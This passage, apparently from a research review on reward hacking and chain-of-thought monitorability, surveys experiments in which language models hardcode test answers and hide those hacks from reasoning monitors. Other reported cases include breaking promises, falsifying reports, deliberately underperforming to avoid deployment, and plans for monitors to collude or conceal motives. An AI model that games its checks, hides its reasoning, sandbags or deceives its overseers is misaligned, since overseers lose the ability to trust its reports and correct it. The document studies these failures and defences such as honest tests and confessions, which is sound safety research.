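Once a monitor's score counts towards reward, a good score may mean either that hacking has become less common or that the monitor can no longer detect it. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, on Python problems with one visible test and used hidden tests to measure hacking. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final code. The researchers penalised early commitment because they expected it to indicate hacking, since a hardcoded answer is available from the start.

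Three training runs used each of these monitors, with different random seeds but the same problems, problem order and other settings. In all six runs, the median suspicion score at the end of training was exactly zero. The hacking rates were 9.4%, 13.3%, 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.0% and 93.8%. Without a monitor in the reward, the rate was 98.4%.

Choosing the model with the lowest average score instead of the lowest median wouldn't have helped. For one monitor, the run that hacked 93.0% of the time had the lowest average of three runs, at 0.020, while the runs that hacked 13.3% and 9.4% of the time averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

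These results suggest that the incentive does not make hacking inevitable. The same reward led to nearly universal hacking in three runs and much less in the other three. With only three runs per monitor, Zhou and Tao can say that both outcomes happen but not how often. They also acknowledge that their scoring made low readings easy to reach, because it penalised an attempt only for committing earlier than the others in its group.

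Their third monitor, a probe, gave readings near zero while the models hacked at least 95% of the time. Like the other two monitors, it had passed a test on recorded attempts before training began. But the researchers had validated it at the end of the code, whereas the training software read it after a short exchange added to the end of the answer. Readings there were near zero from the first recorded step, so the models weren't hiding their hacking from the probe, and it had almost no effect on training.

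### Opaque reasoning without a monitor

In BigMath and Lean, the model's reasoning stopped revealing hacks even when the monitor's verdict didn't affect reward. The BigMath figures imply that the monitor missed about two-thirds of the hacks when reward depended only on the task score. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward raised this to at least 93%.

The effect of monitor pressure in Lean is harder to interpret. When only the task score counted towards reward, the monitor's accuracy was 16.0%, close to the 14.9% it would have scored by approving everything. When its verdict also counted, accuracy fell to 0.8%, but nearly every attempt was then a hack, and approving everything would have scored only 1.6%. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from the rise in hacking. Anwar and colleagues conclude that monitor pressure amplified obfuscation in all three environments.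 The evidence is strong in MBPP and BigMath but weaker in Lean, where the reasoning revealed very little even without this pressure.

Repeating the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different family, produced the same pattern. When the reward was the task score alone, hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2% during training, while the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. When the monitor's verdict counted towards reward, hacking ended at 97.6% and the monitor's accuracy at 1.9%.

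In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found similarly opaque reasoning in larger models whose reward never included a monitor's verdict. They trained three open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model got more reward for exceeding it. In another, the model was told to compare two equally good responses fairly, but it got more reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. The third task asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests.

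Models trained on these rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on rewards that matched the instructions. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the reasoning only after training, flagged 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then exceeded it. The monitor could miss hacks even without a direct contradiction between the instructions and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the limit from the instructions, the monitor did worse on two of the three models and better on the third.

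These models gained nothing by fooling a monitor, so evasion is a poor explanation for their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* offers a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning shapes the reasoning to help produce output that earns reward, and a monitor later reads the same text for a different purpose. The task score doesn't reward the model for keeping the information the monitor needs. If the model can produce the rewarded output without writing about the hack, its reasoning may still describe the task as it was given in the instructions.

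Training on outputs can also affect reasoning indirectly, because the same model produces both. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Tao, found that supervising only the output can make the reasoning less revealing, and that this effect can carry over to new tasks.

Anwar and colleagues derived a limit on how much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought. Let Y be whether an attempt is a hack, Z the reasoning and X the prompt. Compared with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, an ideal monitor that also sees the reasoning can improve its accuracy by at most

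√(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning carries about the hack beyond what the prompt already provides. If that is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), reading the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, however capable the monitor is. Yan and Hewitt saw something like this in practice. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one improved their two measures of monitorability by only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it caught no more hacks in the response-comparison task.

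All this makes it risky to read every unrevealing chain of thought as an attempt to evade a monitor. The relevant comparison is with how often the monitor would have missed the hack anyway. In MBPP, it missed fewer than 8% of hacks when its verdict didn't count and at least 60% when it did. If an investigator didn't know which reward had produced a model, finding one missed hack would multiply the odds in favour of the reward with the monitor by at least 7. The same finding would multiply those odds by only about 1.4 in BigMath and by at most 1.2 in Lean. (These figures are calculations from the reported hacking rates and accuracies, and they take the hack as given.)

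Task rewards don't always make reasoning opaque. Reasoning stayed revealing in MBPP, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that it can become more revealing early in reinforcement learning, though this depends heavily on the training data. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the most capable models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable" and found that reading their reasoning worked better than watching only their actions.

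Developers have accidentally exposed some of those models' reasoning to reward. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

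This kind of exposure may penalise reasoning about hacks less heavily than the experiments did, or not at all. Mythos's reasoning still showed why it had submitted a deliberately worse solution, so its training evidently left some deceptions visible. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning, because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less revealing.

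## A learned habit of hiding or a pursuit of reward

The small Qwen models that learned to hide their hacks from a monitor may have done so out of habit, or they may have learned to work out what earns reward and then do it. These explanations predict different behaviour when the incentives change. Suppose the coding agent's developers stop counting the monitor's verdict towards the reward, and the agent knows this. An agent that disguises special cases out of habit will keep doing so, while one that pursues reward will stop, because the disguise no longer earns it more reward. The argument that hiding increases reward starts from a model that wants reward, so it applies to real models only as far as they have learned to pursue reward itself.

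### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disagreed with the many people who expected very capable models to end up pursuing reward. The training software uses the reward to set how strongly it reinforces the computations that produced an action. The model doesn't need to know that this number exists, let alone want it. If the coding agent gets a reward of 1 after special-casing a test, the update strengthens whatever led it to do that, which may have been the thought that a pass would score well or just an association between contradictory tests and hardcoded answers.

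Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather collect the reward than eat the pizza. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn from rewards without building a separate model of the world. The experiments with monitors mostly used GRPO, one of these methods.

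Reward hacking in today's models doesn't prove him wrong. A model could learn to special-case a test as a habit, the way it learns to indent code, because that unintended solution happened to score well.

The main reply is that habits generalize poorly to other tasks. A habit of hardcoding answers is useless on a task where the grader rewards exceeding a word limit, but an agent that works out what each grader rewards can do well on both. Developers train models on many kinds of tasks, so one general rule might outperform thousands of task-specific ones.

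*Physics of RL*, an essay on when reinforcement learning should produce reward seekers, turns this reply into a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on know-how specific to the task. Let x be the share of attempts that reason about reward, S their average reward and L the average reward of the rest. The core of the toy model resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a fitter variant spreads through a population:

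dx/dt = x(1 − x)(S − L)

Reasoning about reward spreads whenever S is larger than L. But S and L also rise with practice, and the more common approach gets more practice. If 99% of attempts rely on local know-how, L may catch up with S before reasoning about reward spreads, and the model would then finish training with habits rather than a pursuit of reward.

More varied training can favor reward-seeking. If skill at reasoning about graders transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific know-how does, and helps on average, then each new task adds to the practice in reward-seeking that the model gets from the others. In the essay's simulations, even a model that started out very unlikely to reason about reward came to do so when training was diverse enough. The boundary between models that came to reason about reward and those that didn't was roughly a straight line on logarithmic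 scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the number of training environments by a roughly constant factor.

The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that the skill a model gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help at all when it does think about reward. The essay also ignores penalties for long reasoning, which would put a model that stops to think about its grader at a disadvantage. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that a model has little reason to put effort into learning to seek reward if doing so only works when built on local skill, because it could develop that skill further instead. Another reader thought context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

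A further difficulty with the reply is that "do what the user wants" is also a simple rule that works across many tasks, and it earns as much as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Variety in the tasks alone therefore favours general rules over habits, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking over doing what the user wants. Reward-seeking earns more only on tasks where the grader is flawed, which gives developers another reason to fix their tests.

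### Different motives, same training behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a more general framework, the behavioural selection model. It treats training as a process that selects among *cognitive patterns*, meaning any parts of a model's thinking that influence its actions, and it asks which patterns cause themselves to survive. To answer this, they draw a causal graph. Each node is something that the model's actions could bring about, and the arrows run from causes to effects. A simplified version for the coding agent is a single chain:

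special case → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern has influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A pattern that aims for any later point in this chain has a reason to add the special case. Redwood Research describes three central families of patterns that would do about as well as possible under this kind of selection:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment, or something shortly before it in the chain, such as reward. Within-episode reward seekers belong here.
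- **Schemers** want something that comes after influence in deployment, such as long-term power.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives for things early in the chain, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user. None of these motives matches the reward exactly, but training can adjust the bundle until it earns about as much as a deliberate pursuit of reward would.

If training is thorough, models with any of these motives will hack in the same places and hide their hacks wherever hiding earns more reward. Watching them in training therefore doesn't distinguish the motives, so their relative odds stay the same. Those odds depend on how readily each motive arises in the first place, which selection doesn't determine. The framework also leaves out what a model might conclude if it reflected on its own goals, which could matter more than anything in the graph.

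The two motives would lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations. An AI with a set of learned habits, such as disguising special cases in Python, probably won't invent a way to mislead an overseer in a field it has never seen. A capable reward seeker would look for one if it expected a reward for doing so. Redwood Research thinks that the misalignment of current models is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which would put them somewhere between a set of learned habits and a coherent pursuit of reward.

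### Changing only the belief

A reward seeker does what it believes the grader rewards, so changing that belief should change its behaviour. If a developer could change only that belief, a model acting purely from habit would behave as before.

The easiest way to try this is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. This is very close to the choice in Turner's definition, which is to take reward without the task over the task without reward. However, the model may have treated the metadata as one more instruction, and a single example can't show that it makes such choices reliably.

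A bigger problem with prompts is that capable models notice they are being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with the user over the grader because it thought graders would reward loyalty to users. Such a model may be seeking reward while appearing to do the opposite. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in prompts, both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader, but the late one shifted no more than the early one, and in many comparisons it shifted less.

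They therefore trained the models on invented documents instead, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The model later acts on what it has absorbed, with nothing in the prompt to give the test away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature of code that makes no difference to whether the code is correct. One example is whether Python code builds a list with a *list comprehension*, a compact one-line form, or with an ordinary for-loop.
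2. Generate about 4,600 documents claiming that an OpenAI grader rewards comprehensions, and as many claiming that another party, such as users, prefers for-loops. Then generate a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on each collection.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond, because a model might copy the behaviour it had read about. Each collection must also give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. In early experiments where the documents covered only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents about an invented EU rule favouring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the rule, so it used comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model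 that cared only about users might adopt the grader's preferred style, assuming that users share the preference. Documents in which users want the opposite remove the basis for that assumption.

The measure is the difference between the two copies. Write G for the grader, D for the other party, f for the feature and ¬f for its opposite. Then

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy taught that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second term is the same rate for the copy taught the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its solutions and the second uses them in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the other party's preferences. Any effect the documents have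 equally on both copies cancels out.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to change. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore used the difference in log-odds, which are log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p.

### Models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is pursuing, so a gap measured on o3 can't show whether the method works. Højmark and colleagues first tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please graders, setting the grader against users produced a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

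The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks. It still identified the versions that pleased graders and leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame this on the trained model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets of tasks, but not far enough on these three. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the sign of a single gap isn't a reliable guide to what a model is pursuing. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

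The finetuning also changes the preferences it is meant to measure. Before finetuning, the three versions chose their own target's preference in 67–72% of test scenarios where the parties' preferences conflicted. Afterwards they did so in only 37–46%, though still far more often than they chose any other party's preference. The validation is also a fairly easy test in one respect, because a small amount of training on examples may teach a shallow preference, while a motive developed over a long reinforcement learning run could be harder to detect or shift.

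### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from the part of o3's training that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, ten of which placed the coding inside a dilemma, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor. For this measurement, they counted only the style of the code.

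Averaged over all the tasks, the gap towards the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was almost exactly 1 in each case. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. But the trend varied a good deal between sets of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. It was clear on the short Python tasks, but on coding tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the model had moved towards the grader and away from users was only 17%.

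Code style is convenient to measure, but it doesn't harm anyone. The promise-breaking experiment described earlier applied the same method to honesty, with OpenAI's leadership as the other party. A coding agent needed a restricted tool to finish its task, and could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

At the late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. This gap of 78 points was up from 16 points at the earlier checkpoint. The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and by about 68 at the later one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

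A habit of breaking promises, or of keeping them, doesn't explain a difference this large between two copies of the same checkpoint. The calculation sometimes appeared explicitly in the chain of thought. In one transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It noted that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail. It then decided to make the promise and break it, calling its plan "explicit deception", and it didn't tell the user afterwards.

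The documents were fairly closely related to that behaviour. In the scenarios they described, some constraint blocked a task, and the grader rewarded either honestly admitting failure or covertly violating the constraint to finish. The late checkpoint was applying a belief about covert violations to a closely related situation, so it didn't have to discover that deception would be rewarded.

The 9% also doesn't estimate how honest the late checkpoint would be with a better grader. Before the finetuning, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Some of the fall to 9% could be the same side effect seen at the earlier checkpoint, where both sets of documents made broken promises rarer. The gap between the late checkpoint's two copies is more informative, because both were finetuned on documents about honesty.

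### Reward hacking and reward seeking

Reward hacking is a behavior, while reward seeking is a way of choosing what to do, so either can occur without the other. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points rather than finish the race. It exploited the scoring without having any notion of a grader. A coding model might likewise learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped, without considering why that works. Conversely, a reward seeker with a sound grader may do honest work throughout.

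Still, a model that finds varied and sophisticated hacks is more likely to be seeking reward than one that repeats a single trick. Redwood Research trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where the reward depended on unit tests and nobody supervised how the models passed them. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured the models' grader gaps on code style. The documents they used never mentioned editing tests or any other exploit, so if the models had learned only to tamper with tests, their gaps should not have changed.

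The table shows the gaps for the promise-breaking experiment and for comprehensions on short Python tasks. The figures for comprehensions are averages over comparisons of the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap towards the grader (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier o3 checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 |
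| gpt-oss-120b, original | Using comprehensions | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | Using comprehensions | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Using comprehensions | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | Using comprehensions | 15 |

Habits alone don't easily explain the result for gpt-oss-120b. A habit of editing test files shouldn't make a model more inclined to write list comprehensions when it believes a grader likes them. The training seems to have taught the model something more general about satisfying graders.

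Kimi K2.5 moved much less, which matched Redwood Research's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply and reasoned less explicitly about reward. But it was still a reward hacker. After the document finetuning, it edited the test file in 13% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, while the original Kimi never did. Kimi's hacking may have been mostly habit, or the method may have worked less well on Kimi because it comes from a different developer and has less reason to care about an invented OpenAI grader. We can't tell which from such a small gap. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents and finetuning to work reliably, and they warn that finding no gap on a new model could mean that the set-up was poor.

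### Other explanations for the gap

The gap might grow because later checkpoints remember the documents better, rather than because they are more interested in reward. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the late one brought up the documents more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only attempts where the reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the average gap still grew. This check used little data, because it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's attempts on the ten sets of tasks built around dilemmas.

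On the four sets of ordinary coding tasks where Højmark and colleagues counted such remarks, the o3 checkpoints' reasoning also focused almost entirely on the grader and hardly ever mentioned what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or what EU law required. In many cases, then, a checkpoint may have thought only of the grader, rather than weighing it against the developers and choosing it. Code is also more naturally associated with graders than with company leaders, and the link could grow stronger as a model becomes a better programmer. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely connected to code, but they haven't run that experiment. This objection applies less to the promise-breaking result, because there the grader's supposed preference concerned honesty, and in the published transcript the model recalled both parties'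 wishes.

Some evidence comes from the internal representations of other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grows over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. If the model had been acting on habits that didn't depend on the grader, suppressing that representation should have had little effect. But interfering with a model's internals can also disrupt its work in unrelated ways. Højmark and colleagues also class this as evidence that the model is aware of the grader, which is weaker than evidence that it pursues reward.

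All the o3 results come from one training run and from checkpoints that had not gone through safety training, so they don't show how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise. Each rate also comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one comparable finetuning five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, although the five runs shared most of their documents. Variation of that size couldn't produce a 78-point gap.

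Future models may be harder to study in this way because they may notice that someone has implanted a belief. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 attempts for signs of this and confirmed only one case where a model wondered whether the information was a false lead. The search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

A large gap is evidence against a pure kludge, but it doesn't distinguish within-episode reward seekers from schemers, which also try to score well in training and so would act on the same beliefs. The measure doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake (terminal reward seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward seeking), or whether it cares about anything after the current episode.

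Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers could study hiding in the same way by changing what a model believes about a monitor. They could teach one copy of the coding agent that the monitor's verdict counts towards its reward and another that it never does, then give both the same faulty prime test. If the agent disguises special cases out of habit, both copies should do so equally often, but if it is pursuing reward, it should disguise them mainly when it believes the verdict counts.

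## Checks that cannot change the current reward

A within-episode reward seeker has no reason to hide a special case from an auditor who reads the code after the reward is settled. A schemer does, because its plans require it to keep its goals and stay in use, and developers who learn of the special case might retrain or withdraw it.

For this reason, Carlsmith expects schemers to do more to hide their misalignment than reward seekers do, and Redwood Research thinks reward seekers are "probably noticeable at first". Both claims depend on where the episode ends and whether the model and its developers have the same idea of where that is.

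### Why reward seekers should be easier to notice

Redwood Research expects developers to see strong evidence of some kind of misalignment before reward seekers become dangerous, though developers may not be able to tell that the model is a reward seeker in particular. Noticing the problem wouldn't solve it. A developer racing its competitors might keep using a model it knows is misaligned because the model's work is so valuable.

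Developers could get some evidence from checks they keep out of training, such as a thorough set of hidden tests for the coding agent's work whose results never affect the reward. A reward seeker that knows these tests don't count has no reason to pass them. But failing them wouldn't prove that the model is a reward seeker. Redwood Research points out that a schemer might also need to hack, since otherwise training could change its goals.

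Developers might also catch a model trying to take control of its reward directly, for instance by overwriting the file where the training software stores it. A reward seeker cares only about the current episode, so it can't wait for a safer opportunity in a later one, as a schemer could.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to a model's abilities. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can break into a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They couldn't do this themselves, but they can easily see whether the banana appears and give full reward if it does. A within-episode reward seeker will try its best, but a schemer might fail on purpose to keep the developers from learning what it can do.

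In a related OpenAI test, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop OpenAI from deploying it. The late checkpoint took misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples and the released model in 10.8%. OpenAI thinks the released model acted at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or capabilities. Those consequences come after the episode, so a model that wanted only reward on the current episode would have ignored them, unless it suspected that a low score would earn more reward. On this test, the released o3 doesn't look like such a model.

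Schemers may also be harder to tell apart from reward seekers than this suggests. Carlsmith thinks a schemer might be so wary of detection that it doesn't misbehave until it is extremely confident of getting away with it. Until then, it would keep earning reward much as a reward seeker does.

### Honest tests

Developers could try to expose a reward seeker by offering it reward for bad behaviour. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (Karnofsky, 2023) discusses why misalignment might be hard to notice even in a controlled environment where people are looking for it. Carlsmith credits Karnofsky with the point that, in principle, a within-episode reward seeker will reveal its willingness to behave badly in any episode where it knows that bad behaviour earns reward. Carlsmith calls an experiment that truthfully creates such an episode an honest test. The test is designed so that the model does best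 by showing its real goal.

An honest test makes the model a real offer, so the model has no reason to change its behaviour if it recognises the test. In a trap, by contrast, developers present a false opportunity, such as an apparent chance to escape, and watch what the model does. A capable model may recognise the trap and behave well because of that.

In one of Carlsmith's two examples, developers let the model manipulate every part of the process that assigns its reward and see whether it bypasses the usual process to get the maximum reward. In the other, they put it in an episode where dishonest, unhelpful or harmful behaviour earns reward, and give it credible evidence of this. Redwood Research's version offers the model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container.

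An honest test for the coding agent could use the prime function with a correct test suite. The developers would tell the agent, truthfully, that the training software will read its reward from a file the agent can edit. They would add that the user still wants working code, and that the developers will read the record next week and may decide not to release the model. A model that wants correct code would write the function, while a within-episode reward seeker would put the highest possible reward in the file, as it doesn't care what the developers decide next week.

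The remark about the user is important because an obedient model might also edit the file if the developers simply invited it to. The test can expose reward-seeking only if the reward conflicts with something the model would otherwise have reason to do.

Honest tests are much less reliable for schemers. Developers know what a within-episode reward seeker wants but not what a schemer wants, so they would have to offer a schemer something flexible. Carlsmith suggests a secure computing cluster that the model can use as it likes. The schemer may want something the cluster can't provide. Even if it likes the offer, it may expect to get much more later by continuing to seem aligned.

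Real models may have mixed motives. Redwood Research expects an honest test to work even on a model that mostly wants reward but also has a weak long-term goal, because the large immediate reward would probably outweigh it. If a test confirms that a model is a within-episode reward seeker, the developers learn which incentives it responds to. Carlsmith thinks this would help them predict its behaviour and get useful work from it, provided they keep control.

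### Whether the model believes the offer

An honest test can fail because the model thinks the offer is a trick. Redwood Research considers this highly plausible. The model can't easily tell whether the developers will let it collect the reward or will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against the misbehavior. An interruption matters even to a model that wants only reward on the current episode, because it comes before the reward.

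A small calculation shows how much trust the test needs. Let t be the model's estimate of the chance that the offer is genuine, M the reward for accepting a genuine offer, and d the reward for behaving well instead. If accepting a false offer earns nothing, a reward seeker accepts when

t · M > d

If M is 1 and good behaviour earns 0.9, the model must be more than 90% sure that the offer is genuine. Developers can make the test less demanding by using a task on which good behaviour earns little. If it earns only 0.1, the model needs to be just over 10% sure. Developers could also offer a far larger reward than usual, but that helps only if the model values the extra reward, and training with rewards between 0 and 1 might not teach it to.

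Because the test depends on trust, developers learn more about a model's motives when it accepts the offer than when it refuses. A model that refuses may be well behaved, but it may also be a schemer, a reward seeker that didn't believe the developers, or an *influence seeker*, a model that wants its own way of thinking to be kept and deployed even if that means less reward now. If well-behaved models always refuse and reward seekers refuse 80% of the time out of suspicion, a refusal reduces the odds that the model is a reward seeker by only a fifth. Karnofsky warns against reading too much into reassuring evidence of this kind.

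Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty with their models. But many safety evaluations are traps, and Carlsmith notes that trust will be harder to earn if developers have been deceiving the model elsewhere. Each trap a model discovers therefore makes the developer's honest offers less believable.

Redwood Research also suggests training the model to be more trusting. For instance, developers could run many episodes in which they truthfully tell the model how they will calculate its reward. These statements should concern harmless matters, such as code style. If training repeatedly rewarded the model for accepting offers to misbehave, it might accept the next one out of habit, and the test would no longer show what the model wanted before this training. Redwood Research warns that both suggestions may fail.

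Developers could also finetune the model on documents that truthfully describe the offer. In experiments by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents in this way to change models' beliefs about graders. Apollo's list of research problems, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, cites a finding by Slocum and colleagues (2025) that models usually retain plausible facts learned this way, but not implausible ones. This may limit the approach, because a promise to let an AI set its own reward may sound implausible even when it is true.

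### Reports with a reward of their own

Developers can reward honesty without handing over control of the reward. They can ask the model for a report on its finished work and reward the report separately, for accuracy alone. The report is then a new episode. The coding agent has already earned its reward for the work. If it wants only reward on the current episode, it should describe the special case when doing so earns the most reward for the report.

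If the work and the report share a reward, the agent can have an incentive to hide a hack instead of confessing it. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses that point if its closing message reveals a hack. Mentioning the special case would then leave it with no reward. Whether the agent gains more by hiding or confessing a hack therefore depends on how the developers calculate the reward.

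Redwood Research makes a similar argument about using one copy of a model to monitor another. Two schemers might cover for each other, but a within-episode reward seeker has little reason to protect the copy it monitors, because it gains nothing from that copy's success and could lose reward for failing to report misconduct.

This stops working when the misconduct is too subtle for the developers to recognise even after careful inspection. The monitor may then expect no reward for reporting it. The other copy might also persuade or manipulate the monitor into letting an attack through.

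When a model reports on its own work, developers also have to consider what it does before the report. If an admission could later reduce the reward for the work, the model would have a reason, while still working, to make its report less revealing, perhaps by leaving a misleading comment in the code. It would not have that reason if an admission couldn't affect the reward for the work.

### OpenAI's confessions

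OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that follows this design. After the model answers a user, it receives a request for a confession. In the confession, the model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model can keep the reward for a hack and get more by admitting to it.

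OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and evaluated it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that it didn't admit must be higher, unless every case involved a violation. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought.

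In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It didn't count the words reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right, which could trick a grader that was bad at counting. The model then wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet the requirement.

OpenAI used tasks like this to test whether the model would also learn to trick the confession grader. It trained the model with a weak judge that scored both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its failures.

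Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this result in terms of expected reward. On a hard coding problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so hacking pays. The confession is a different task. The model can often show exactly how it hacked the tests, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole solution for faults. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and u the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more if

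v > u

This can hold even if the judge is easy to fool. If a denial succeeds half the time, an honest admission only has to succeed slightly more often.

The inequality can fail when a hack is difficult to explain. In a made-up example, the judge accepts a denial 98% of the time because it almost never notices the hack, but accepts an honest account only 90% of the time because it sometimes misunderstands the explanation. A reward seeker would then deny the hack or confess to something trivial. Success with miscounted words may therefore not carry over to subtle tampering.

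Barak and colleagues later used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared the model's confessions before and after it. They checked whether the model admitted that its bad behaviour had caused it to fail an objective, or only mentioned the behaviour elsewhere in the confession. Training made the model admit the failure outright more often, and say less often that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. When the model had behaved well, training changed its confessions little.

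In one evaluation, confessions seemed to get worse. The model had learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it submitted wrong answers. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. An overseer wouldn't learn the model's motive from such a confession, and the motive is the important part in this test.

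A report can also mention a hack without making clear that it was one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every AI agent that cheated on coding tasks knew what it was doing, but that how much agents disclosed to the user varied widely between models. Many partial disclosures used neutral terms such as "compatibility value", which identified the special case without admitting that it broke the specification. Barak and colleagues' distinction between admitting a failure and merely mentioning the behaviour would catch these disclosures, because to admit a failure the model must state which objective it failed.

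Some methods for getting honest answers don't involve a separate reward. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested several on models that made statements they believed to be false. The best ones used finetuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encouraged honesty. Ghosh's agents named their special cases every time he simply asked for a final report, so honest reports alone aren't evidence that a model is pursuing reward.

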